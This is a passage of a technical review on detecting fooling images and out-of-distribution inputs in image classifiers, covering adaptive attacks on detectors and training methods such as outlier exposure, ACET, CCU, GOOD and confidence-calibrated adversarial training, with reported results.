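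Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that likelihood-based detectors fail because they work in pixel space, not because likelihood itself is unsuitable. They instead use a diffusion model (explained below) to estimate likelihood from the features of a pretrained encoder, and report results on a par with the best detectors. This removes much of the advantage of flat or smooth pictures. But the method shares a weakness with feature distances, because an image whose features match a photograph's gets the same likelihood as the photograph, whatever its pixels look like.

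### One generative model for each class

A generative model can also replace the classifier. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained a separate VAE on each of the ten digits. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), searches each VAE for the latent code that best reproduces the image, trying 8,000 random codes and improving the best one with 50 gradient steps. It then chooses the class with the highest likelihood. Apart from a penalty for unusual codes, a class's log-likelihood falls with the squared pixel distance from the image to its best reproduction. An image far from every digit therefore gets a low likelihood in all ten classes.

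Softmax could still turn ten tiny likelihoods into high confidence, because it looks only at their ratios. Schott and colleagues prevent this by adding a constant η to each (scaled) likelihood qᵢ before dividing by the total:

pᵢ = (qᵢ + η) / Σⱼ (qⱼ + η)

If one class has a q of 0.000001 and the other nine each have 0.000000001, the ordinary formula gives the first class a probability of 99%. With η = 0.01, every class gets about 10%.

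Schott and colleagues then tried to make fooling images, starting from random noise and following the gradient towards a chosen digit until its probability reached 90%. An ordinary network and one that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples both gave high confidence to unrecognisable images, but ABS did not. Adding η to ordinary networks had no such benefit, presumably because their outputs can become so large far from the data that a small constant makes no difference. The ABS result is direct evidence that a generative classifier can resist static-like fooling images, although Schott and colleagues show examples instead of a success rate, and they started the search only from noise. A nearly blank image might be a harder test because it is closer to a thin digit.

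They tested adversarial examples much more thoroughly, with many attacks for each distance measure. The table gives the share of MNIST digits that each system still classified correctly under all of these attacks. Binary ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

| System | L2 distance up to 1.5 | L∞ distance up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8% | 0% | 19% |
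| Madry and colleagues | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Many of the images that fooled ABS looked like something between two digits, so people might hesitate over them too. The search through latent codes blocks ordinary gradient attacks, which may make the method seem more robust than it is. However, Schott and colleagues also used attacks that need no gradients and designed one specifically against ABS. They could guarantee robustness only up to an average L2 distance of 0.69. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, the method was only 54% accurate on unaltered photographs.

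### Why success on digits did not carry over

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that even a nearly perfect generative classifier can have adversarial examples that no likelihood threshold can detect. Their example uses two classes of points in many dimensions. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radii 1 and 1 + Δ, and nearly all of class 1 lies further out. A tiny share of each class lies inside radius 1, where class 0 is far more common. The model has learned class 1 perfectly but treats class 0 as spread evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

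With 500 dimensions and Δ = 0.1, only about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of that ball's volume is inside radius 1, so the model assigns almost no class 0 probability there. If the true shares inside are one in a million for class 0 and one in a trillion for class 1, the model wrongly labels the inner region class 1 with near certainty. This error barely matters on average because so few points fall there. But an attacker can move almost any class 0 point into the region by shifting it at most 0.1, which also raises its likelihood. The proof rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that every generative classifier fails.

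Fetaya and colleagues used versions of Glow that were 99.3% accurate on MNIST and 84.0% on CIFAR-10. They blended pairs of real images from different classes and checked the likelihood at each step. On MNIST, only 0.5% of the pairs stayed above the detector's threshold at every step. On CIFAR-10, all 1,179 pairs did, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of real test photographs. On average, the blends were slightly more probable than real photographs, as the variance account would predict, because averaging two unrelated pictures reduces contrast.

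The boundary attack starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves towards the target image while keeping the wrong label. When Fetaya and colleagues also required the altered image to stay above the likelihood threshold, the attack always succeeded on CIFAR-10 within an L2 distance of 0.13, but never on MNIST within 1.5. The attack could not start from images of random noise because they were too easy to detect.

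The cause seems to be that the label contributes little to the likelihood. In a ten-class problem, the model is 99.999% confident in a class if its log-likelihood is about 14 higher than that of each other class, but the log-likelihood of a whole CIFAR-10 image runs into the thousands. During training, the model therefore raises the likelihood mainly by predicting backgrounds and textures. To check this, Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it again gave blends of two images as high a probability as real ones.

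### Detectors based on diffusion models

By learning to remove noise from images, a diffusion model learns the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the pixels, which points towards more probable images. (Statisticians call this gradient the score, which is different from a detector's outlier score.) Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that the gradient at a single image carries too little information to identify adversarial examples reliably, so they average the gradients over various perturbations of the image.

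The detector compares this average with those of natural images using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. Zhang and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is larger between natural and adversarial images than among natural ones, and report better detection than earlier methods. Their proof doesn't extend to fooling images. A gradient gives the direction in which the probability rises but not the probability itself, and a diffusion model may easily remove noise from a flat or smooth picture. The detector could therefore classify such a picture as normal, though this is a conjecture.

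Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) say in *USAD* that attacks using diffusion models can defeat this detector. Their own method takes a batch of recent inputs and tests whether their features differ from those of clean images in overall spread and in their response to added noise. Using a batch avoids the problem that it is impossible to tell from one image which distribution it came from.

On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected essentially every batch of ten PGD examples with changes of up to 4/255. Against an attack designed to evade it, it detected 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of twenty. Mixing in clean images weakens the test. When 40 of 50 images were clean, it raised the alarm only 35% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also warn that harmless changes in the incoming images can trigger it. All the attacks in these tests perturbed real photographs. An attacker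 who needs only one fooling image to get through would hardly affect the statistics of a batch.

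## Tests against attackers who know the detector

The images that a fixed attack finds often have something in common besides being misclassified, such as unusually high classifier confidence. A detector can catch nearly all of them by checking for that trait, but an attacker who knows this can search for adversarial examples that lack it.

In general terms, an adaptive attack minimises

size of the change + c · (classifier term + detector term)

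The classifier term is zero once the network gives the wrong label, and the detector term is zero once the outlier score falls below the threshold. The constant c weights these two terms relative to the size of the change.

The detector by Roth and colleagues, one of those in Tramèr's audit, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the logits shift, on the assumption that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than photographs. The assumption holds for the usual attacks, but for different reasons. CW looks for the smallest change that fools the network, so its images lie just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can change the label back. PGD makes the network far more confident than it is about ordinary photographs, and noise reduces that confidence.

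Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested this detector on CIFAR-10 in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), allowing changes of up to 8/255. Its designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% in this setting. Tramèr and colleagues searched for images whose logits matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The detector caught 17% of these, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When the search also took the noise into account, the detector caught none.

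### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers. They tried all three levels of attacker knowledge, from unaware of the detector to fully informed about it. All ten detectors failed. The table gives the main results. It includes the average L2 size of the changes to the images because a detector could still be useful if it forced attackers to make visible changes.

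| Detector | Images | CW examples stopped, unaware attacker | Change needed with no detector | Change needed to evade the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that sees the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network that sees inner features | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | No figure | 2.05 | 3.81 |
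| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Blurring the image | MNIST | 80% | 2.05 | 2.05 |

Three of the ten detectors use a neural network trained on adversarial examples. One of these adds an extra class for them, much as Nguyen and colleagues did for fooling images. It caught 98.5% of attacks when the attackers were unaware of it, but none when they were fully informed. The fully informed attackers needed changes only about 10% larger than with no detector. Attackers who did not know the parameters trained a substitute on half the data, and 98% of the images they made with it also fooled a detector trained on the other half. These images needed an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 without a detector.

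The network that takes inner features as input detected 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against CW, it detected 81% while rejecting 28% of normal images. Its original tests therefore greatly overstated its performance, even against attackers who didn't know about it.

Three more detectors use principal components. One trains a classifier on only the first few components of each digit, so that an attacker cannot use the rest. With 25 components, this classifier was nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network with all 784, but an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool than either. A second detector applies principal components to a network's inner layers. It caught 62% of CW examples on MNIST at its first stage, but rejected 37% of normal digits.

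The remaining four detectors use statistical tests or disturb the network or the image. Normal and adversarial images from CIFAR-10 did not differ significantly in a test of maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole sets of images, even with sets of 10,000. Rejecting images with low kernel density could not work on CIFAR-10 either, because the adversarial version had a higher density than the original for 80% of the photographs. Feinman and colleagues had found that 92.4% of CW examples had a lower density than the original. The two groups used different networks, which may explain the disagreement.

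The detector based on dropout uncertainty was the hardest to evade. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then rewrote the objective so that the optimiser could make steady progress, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have reported that the detector was robust. On CIFAR-10, the successful attack needed changes about five times as large as those needed without a detector, but people still could not see them.

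Tramèr later proved that a detector that withstood every attack up to a given size would imply the existence of a classifier that withstands attacks up to half that size, which makes these failures less surprising.

### Why digits are easier to protect than photographs

Detectors based on kernel density and principal components both worked on MNIST against attackers who didn't know about them, but not on CIFAR-10. The principal-component detector worked on MNIST because of the digits' black border, which MNIST's creators added by centring each digit on a larger grid. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 of the 784 components, which mainly describe the border, account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A typical attack turns some of the border slightly grey, which makes it detectable, but an attacker who knows about the detector can leave the border unchanged.

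CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the components of these photographs and those of CW examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported good results on CIFAR-10 against FGSM and an iterative attack other than CW.

The kernel density detector works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier research had found that such classifiers resist attacks on handwritten digits. An attacker who knew the detector had to change MNIST images by an average of 3.81 to evade it, and people begin to notice changes of that size. An attacker without the detector's exact data could evade it with changes of the same size, using a density estimate from a separate 5% of the training images.

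The size of the original perturbation matters too. On MNIST, an average change of 2.05 spread over a digit's 784 values is about 0.07 per value (as a root mean square), or 19 steps on a 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.17 spread over 3,072 values is less than one step. A detector that makes attackers double their changes can therefore expose them on MNIST, but even a fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 keeps the changes under five steps, so success on digits is weak evidence that a detector will protect photographs.

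### OpenMax against photographs and fooling images

Carlini and Wagner attacked only natural images. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested one detector, OpenMax, which Boult had helped design, on both natural images and fooling images. They fitted OpenMax to GoogLeNet and started from eight photographs that it labelled correctly and four images that it labelled "unknown": two of Nguyen and colleagues' evolved patterns and two images of uniform noise.

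The attacks started from each image and aimed for every other ImageNet class by moving the logits towards a target. An ordinary target had a logit of 100 for the chosen class and −100 for every other class. A class-average target was the mean activation vector that OpenMax uses to represent the chosen class. The table gives the share of classes reached.

| Starting image | Ordinary target | Class-average target |
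|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a marmot | 64.5% | 99.5% |
| Photograph of a wine bottle | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| Average of all eight photographs | 81.2% | 99.5% |
| Evolved patterns | 81.8% and 72.9% | 98.2% and 94.7% |
| Uniform noise | 79.3% and 75.3% | 95.6% and 95.1% |

OpenMax blocked some attacks that aimed for one large logit and equally low values for the rest, whereas the same attacks on an ordinary softmax layer reached at least 99% of classes from every image. These targets lack the raised logits for related classes that a real object produces. When Rozsa and colleagues used each class's average logits as targets, which include those raised values, they found no significant difference between OpenMax and softmax.

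The attack changed the images very little. On a scale where 1 means that two images look identical, the noise scored 0.999 after the attack and the photographs at least 0.99. Uniform noise is far from every photograph in pixel space and remained so after the attack, but its logits came close enough to the average of almost any class for OpenMax to accept it. The marmot photograph started close to the data in pixel space, and the attack could move its logits to the same places. Distance in pixel space therefore does not determine distance in feature space, and a detector that measures only a network's late features can accept images far from the data and images near it for the same reason.

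Rozsa and colleagues tested only one network and twelve images, though each image had about 1,000 targets. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the chosen class ranked first, even with low confidence. For example, OpenMax correctly labelled a photograph of a stingray with 92.2% confidence, but labelled the altered version "goldfish" with only 28.9%. Bendale and Boult's original method can also reject images with low confidence, which would have stopped some of these attacks. But the search ended as soon as the label changed, so the attacks were not optimised for higher confidence.

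### Attacks that start from outliers

An attacker can also start from an image of a kind that the classifier was not trained on. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, slightly changed such out-of-distribution (OOD) images so that the network gave them a chosen label. The results are fooling images because people see no object of that class in them, but those made from photographs still show a recognisable subject.

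On CIFAR-10, the ODIN detector caught more than 78% of unaltered OOD images. After adversarial changes of up to 8/255, it missed 81.6% of a set of photographs from the internet, and after changes of up to 16/255 it missed 98.7%. The attack needed no separate term for the detector because ODIN rejects images with low confidence, and attacking the classifier already raises confidence. A network trained to give low confidence to outliers did better, missing at most 47.5% of the altered images, though Sehwag and colleagues suspect that its gradients were uninformative and weakened the attack.

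ODIN's results on the altered noise images varied between networks. With one network, it missed none of them at 8/255 and 4.2% at 16/255. With another, it missed almost all of them.

Defences that had worked against ordinary adversarial examples were also less effective when attacks started from outliers. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on such adversarial examples. With randomly chosen target classes, 22.9% of attacks succeeded when they started from CIFAR-10 photographs and 87.9% when they started from Gaussian noise. The gap nearly disappeared (5.1% against 7.1%) when the target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the starting image, so noise is an easier start for only some targets. On MNIST, 0.6% of attacks from digits succeeded against a network with certified robustness, compared with 72.1% of attacks from ImageNet photographs.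 The network's certificate covers only small changes to digits.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), Song, Sehwag and colleagues then attacked six detectors and the classifier together. They set each detector to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images and allowed changes of up to 8/255. The table gives the share of outliers that each detector missed.

| Detector | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, altered | Gaussian noise, altered | Uniform noise, altered |
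|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 73.1% |
| Network Agnostophobia (trained with outliers) | 22.2% | 97.1% | 45.8% | 35.6% |
| Outlier Exposure (trained with outliers) | 31.1% | 100% | 71.2% | 21.8% |
| Mahalanobis score | 7.3% | 88.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Autoencoder (reconstruction error) | 53.5% | 82.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Deep-SVDD (a sphere around normal features) | 58.6% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 59.6% |

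Every detector missed most of the altered photographs, but the Mahalanobis score and the autoencoder rejected all of the altered noise. The autoencoder compares the image with its reconstruction in pixel space, where small changes cannot bring noise close to a photograph. The Mahalanobis score may have rejected the noise because it uses early layers, which keep more detail than the logits that OpenMax uses.

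However, the limit of 8/255 is artificial for attacks that start from noise, because noise, unlike a photograph, has no subject that an attacker may want to preserve. *Better the Devil you Know* makes the same point and predicts that these attacks would succeed more often without a limit. The perfect results in the table therefore apply only to small changes.

Borji tested much larger changes, using the heavily altered photographs that the network still labels correctly but people mostly cannot. At an L2 distance of about 12, seven times the usual maximum, a Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images while rejecting 5% of normal ones. When Borji added a small penalty for Mahalanobis distance to the search, the detector caught none. The network still gave the correct label at least 99% of the time, and the changes remained large. The new images also evaded a second detector that Borji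 had fitted to separate data, so the attacker needed to know only the type of detector. The experiment started from photographs, so it doesn't show what an unlimited search from noise would achieve.

### Better tests and cheaper attacks

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr's team examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including several detectors, and got past all of them. Many of the designers had reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

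One of the thirteen defences was a generative classifier that also rejected images with unusual class probabilities. Its CIFAR-10 version classified images using features from an ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues fooled it every time by altering an image so that its features matched those of a photograph from another class. On MNIST, the system's labels depended partly on chance. Each altered digit fooled it about 90% of the time, and it also mislabelled unaltered digits about 10% of the time.

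Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needs a different one. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* has since made some progress towards automation, with a single attack that makes adversarial examples resemble natural images at every layer of the network. The attack worked against four detectors of adversarial examples, two detectors of changes in a data set and one OOD detector.

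AI agents can also do part of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the descriptions and code of published defences and asked them to produce images that defeat them. A group of agents together broke 37% of the 51 real implementations, some of which were detectors, and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. In a March 2025 version of the benchmark, the best agent broke 21% of the real implementations. The researchers caution that breaking an implementation does not prove that the best form of the defence would fail. Agents have become much better at programming since 2025, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

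Researchers still don't always test detectors against attackers who know about them. *VoteAlign* (2026) introduces a detector for CLIP and evaluates it on attacks aimed only at the classifier. *TriScore* (2026) describes tests of a new OOD detector against an attacker with full access to it.

### Would real attackers go to this trouble?

Some researchers object that these tests assume a kind of attacker who is rare in practice. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts that Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for network intrusion detection systems, since outsiders have no access to the gradients, cannot easily query the system, and can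 alter traffic only within narrow limits.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases of supposedly real attacks. In some, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goal. This is good evidence that documented attacks are rare, but evasions that nobody notices would not be documented.

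Evading a detector can also make an attack less effective. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a detector that checks whether a network's decision stays the same when the input changes slightly. With changes of up to 4/255, its AUROC was 80% for a fixed attack and 9% for an adaptive one, so the adaptively altered images usually looked more normal to the detector than real ones. But the more weight the attack gave to evasion, the less often it fooled the classifier. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns placed in a scene. One defence looks for properties that patches generally need, and removing those properties made the patches less effective. In contrast, Borji's attack evaded the Mahalanobis detector with no measurable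 loss of effectiveness.

The objection is weaker for images than for network traffic, because anyone who uploads a picture can set its pixels freely. Attackers don't always need full access either. Carlini and Wagner's attackers often succeeded with a substitute model, and the evolutionary searches for fooling images used only a network's outputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could similarly try random changes and keep the best.

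Sehwag and colleagues showed that such an attack can work on a commercial service. Clarifai sold a model that sorts images into "safe" and four objectionable categories, such as "explicit" and "gore". The researchers could see the model's confidence scores for images they sent, but not its parameters. They started from 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise that the model had labelled "safe". For each of the other four categories, they altered each image until the model placed it there. This took an average of 3,000 queries, and the model's average confidence in the wrong category was 70%. They suggest that someone could flood a website with such images to waste its human moderators' time.

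## Experiments in training classifiers to be unsure away from the data

Ordinary training shows a classifier only images from its classes, so it doesn't control the network's confidence on static or on photographs of other things. A designer can add such images to the training set and penalise confidence on them. Nguyen and colleagues added a separate class for fooling images, but on handwritten digits the retrained network still mistook new fooling images for digits. Later methods instead train the network to spread its probability evenly over its existing classes, and the detector rejects any image with low confidence.

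### Example outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers on labelled photographs x and unlabelled outliers x′ together. With K classes, the loss is

average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y is the correct label. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K. With ten classes, an even spread gives a loss of 2.30, while giving one class 91% and the others 1% each gives a loss of 4.15. The weight λ, which was 0.5 for images, sets how much the outliers count.

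The training outliers for CIFAR were small web photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding those also in CIFAR. Average AUROC on kinds of outlier absent from training rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 94.7% to 99.6%, although the training outliers were photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy hardly changed.

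The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A random 50,000 images from the collection worked almost as well as a larger sample, but CIFAR-10 photographs, which show only ten subjects, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Training photographs with added noise did not work as outliers either, because the network memorised the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. The network that Nguyen and colleagues retrained had similarly learned the style of their image generator.

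Outlier exposure also weakened the likelihood paradox. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a PixelCNN to give outliers a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs, its AUROC for detecting house numbers as outliers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%.

The loss lowers confidence on the outliers themselves, but not on inputs slightly different from them. In the tests by Song and colleagues, a detector trained with this loss missed every ImageNet photograph that the attacker had altered.

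### The worst case near noise

Hein and colleagues proposed a remedy along with their theorem about ReLU networks. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) starts from a noise image z, searches nearby for the image u on which the network is most confident, and lowers the confidence there. If c(u) is the confidence, the loss is

classification cost + λ · average over z of [ max over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of log c(u) ]

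The search is a PGD attack of 40 steps with ε = 0.3. With λ = 1, half of each training batch is noise. Hein and colleagues made the noise by scrambling the pixels of training photographs or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. For comparison, they also trained networks without the search, so the loss lowered confidence only on the noise images themselves. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 networks, using a stronger attack of 200 steps for the optimised noise.

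| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise without the search | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise optimised for confidence | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 3.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |

Only ACET detected the optimised noise. It made no difference for CIFAR-100 photographs, but it raised the AUROC for photographs of house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from training on noise, since the network trained on noise without the search reached 97.8%. More surprisingly, ACET also improved the detection of adversarial examples, although the network had never trained on an altered photograph. On CIFAR-10 the improvement only brought detection up to the level of guessing. The AUROC was 77.8% for the network trained on house numbers and 26.7% for the one trained on CIFAR-100. The adversarial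 perturbations were large, up to 0.1 per value on the three colour data sets, which is three times the usual limit.

ACET changed the test error by less than half a percentage point on each of four data sets, but it didn't protect against every kind of noise. When Hein and colleagues tested it with brightened and clipped uniform noise, the CIFAR-10 network still gave more than 95% confidence on 3.4% of the images, and the network trained on house numbers did so on 50.2%.

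### Guaranteed doubt far from the data

A network trained with ACET is still a ReLU network, so its confidence must still rise far enough from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the classifier's output as well as its training. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), adds two models of pixel density, one for normal images and one for outliers. If qₖ(x) is the network's own probability for class k, the final probability is

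pₖ(x) = [ qₖ(x) · p(x|in) + (λ/K) · p(x|out) ] / [ p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out) ]

Here λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to normal images, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The formula takes a weighted average of the network's class probabilities and a uniform distribution, so the ranking of the classes never changes. The weights depend on the image's density under the normal and outlier models. If the network gives one of ten classes a probability of 99.9%, and the image is 100 times as probable under the normal model as under the outlier model, the final confidence is 99%. It falls to 55% if the two densities are equal, and to 10.1% if the normal density is a thousandth of the outlier density.

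Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians, and the proof requires every outlier Gaussian to be wider than every normal one. The normal density then fades faster with distance. The confidence obeys

pₖ(x) ≤ (1/K) · [ 1 + ((K − 1)/λ) · p(x|in)/p(x|out) ]

If the normal and outlier densities are single Gaussians with the same centre and peak height, and widths of 1 and 2 respectively, their ratio at distance d from the centre is exp(−3d²/8). With ten classes, confidence is then at most 13.1% at a distance of 3 and 10.01% at a distance of 5, whatever the network outputs. Meinke and Hein also bound the confidence over a whole ball by combining the highest normal density the ball could contain with the lowest outlier density.

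The CCU paper took 200 images of uniform noise and found, around each, the largest ball in which CCU could guarantee a confidence of at most 11% (1.1% for CIFAR-100). It then attacked CCU and other detectors inside these balls, counting an attack as successful if the detector scored the optimised noise as more normal than the median real image. On CIFAR-10, every attack succeeded against ordinary confidence, ODIN, outlier exposure and the Mahalanobis score, but none succeeded against ACET or CCU. Against ACET, 3.0% of attacks succeeded on house numbers and 3.5% on CIFAR-100.

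The Mahalanobis score had rejected all altered noise in the tests by Song and colleagues. Meinke and Hein computed it from the last features only, so their different result may mean that early layers had protected the score, although the attacks also had different limits.

CCU's guarantee depends on how well its pixel densities fit the data. A flat grey image lies near the average photograph, where the narrower Gaussians for normal data may well give the higher density. If so, the theorem offers no protection against a nearly blank fooling image. This inference comes from the formula, and Meinke and Hein did not test it.

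### Guarantees around photographs of other things

Gaussians fitted to pixels also can't distinguish a chimpanzee from a dog. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) bounded the confidence around such photographs by tracking intervals through the network. If each pixel value can change by up to ε, it has a lowest and a highest possible value. A unit's weighted sum is highest when the inputs with positive weights are at their highest and those with negative weights are at their lowest. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and has weight 2, and another lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and has weight −3, their weighted sum lies between −0.1 and 0.9, which ReLU turns into 0 to 0.9. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives an upper bound on the gap between any two logits. If none of ten logits can exceed another by more than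 1, confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23.2%.

The training method, GOOD, adds a penalty of log(g²/2 + 1) for each outlier, where g is the largest possible gap. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, some of the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images show cars, dogs and other CIFAR-10 subjects, so penalising them also lowers confidence on CIFAR-10's own images. A variant, GOOD-80, therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch.

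The certified L∞ radius was 0.3 for digits, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the AUROC for CIFAR-10 networks. No attack within the certified radius can push the AUROC below the guaranteed figure.

| Training | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 photographs, unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed | Uniform noise, attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% | 56.4% | 0% |
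| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% | 75.7% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| CCU | 91.6% | 93.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% |

The guarantee is strong for noise but weak for photographs similar to the training images. GOOD-80 has a guaranteed AUROC of only 42.3% on attacked CIFAR-100 images, so it might do worse than guessing, although this is still higher than the AUROC outlier exposure achieved under actual attack. House numbers are easier to tell from photographs, and the fully certified network trained on them had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 images. ACET has the best measured result on attacked photographs, but Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that flat gradients can make attacks fail, so the true figure may be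 lower.

They were struck by how little the guarantee reduced accuracy. An earlier network that used the same interval method to certify correct labels within a radius of 2/255 around CIFAR-10 photographs was only 71.2% accurate.

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defences with better adapted attacks. They also built a classifier that combines certified detection with high accuracy and, after a slight change to its architecture, provably avoids growing more confident far from the data. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model to remove noise, which lets them certify detection within an L2 ball for any network without retraining it.

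### Less confidence with every step from a photograph

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. At each step it attacks the training photographs and teaches the network to give the altered versions their original labels. This trains the network to be highly confident everywhere within the attack's limit, but does not specify how it should behave just beyond that limit.

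Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, asked for less confidence as the perturbation δ grows. The training target for an altered photograph is

λ · (100% for the correct class) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))¹⁰

With ten classes, the target probability for the correct class is 100% for the unaltered photograph, 41% after a change of a tenth of the limit ε, and 10.1% after a change of half the limit. Stutz and colleagues hoped that the network would also stay unsure beyond the limit, so that a confidence threshold would catch attacks unlike those in training.

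Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified images and used attacks that maximise confidence in a wrong class. They ran up to seven attacks on each image, many with repeated restarts, and counted only the most successful result. The table gives the error rate among images that pass the threshold. In training, changes were at most 0.3 per value for digits and 0.03 for the other data. The larger limits were 0.4 and 0.06, and the L2 limits were 3 and 2, respectively. To make fooling images, they started from uniform noise and changed it to raise the confidence, with the same limit as in training.

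| Data and method | Limit used in training | Larger limit | L2 limit | Fooling images accepted | Error on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial training | 1.7% | 100% | 81.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Digits, confidence-calibrated | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| House numbers, adversarial training | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% | 86.3% | 3.4% |
| House numbers, confidence-calibrated | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 2.9% |
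| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 75.0% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 0% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis score | 94.1% | 95.3% | 90.6% | 2.4% | 6.4% |

The confidence-calibrated networks rejected every fooling image, although they had not trained on noise or outliers. The size of the changes was again limited, so a search without that limit might still succeed. Against adversarial examples, the method handled larger changes well on digits, but on CIFAR-10 it did about as badly as adversarial training when the L∞ limit doubled.

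The last row separates the two problems clearly. The Mahalanobis score rejected nearly all the noise and failed on nearly all the altered photographs.

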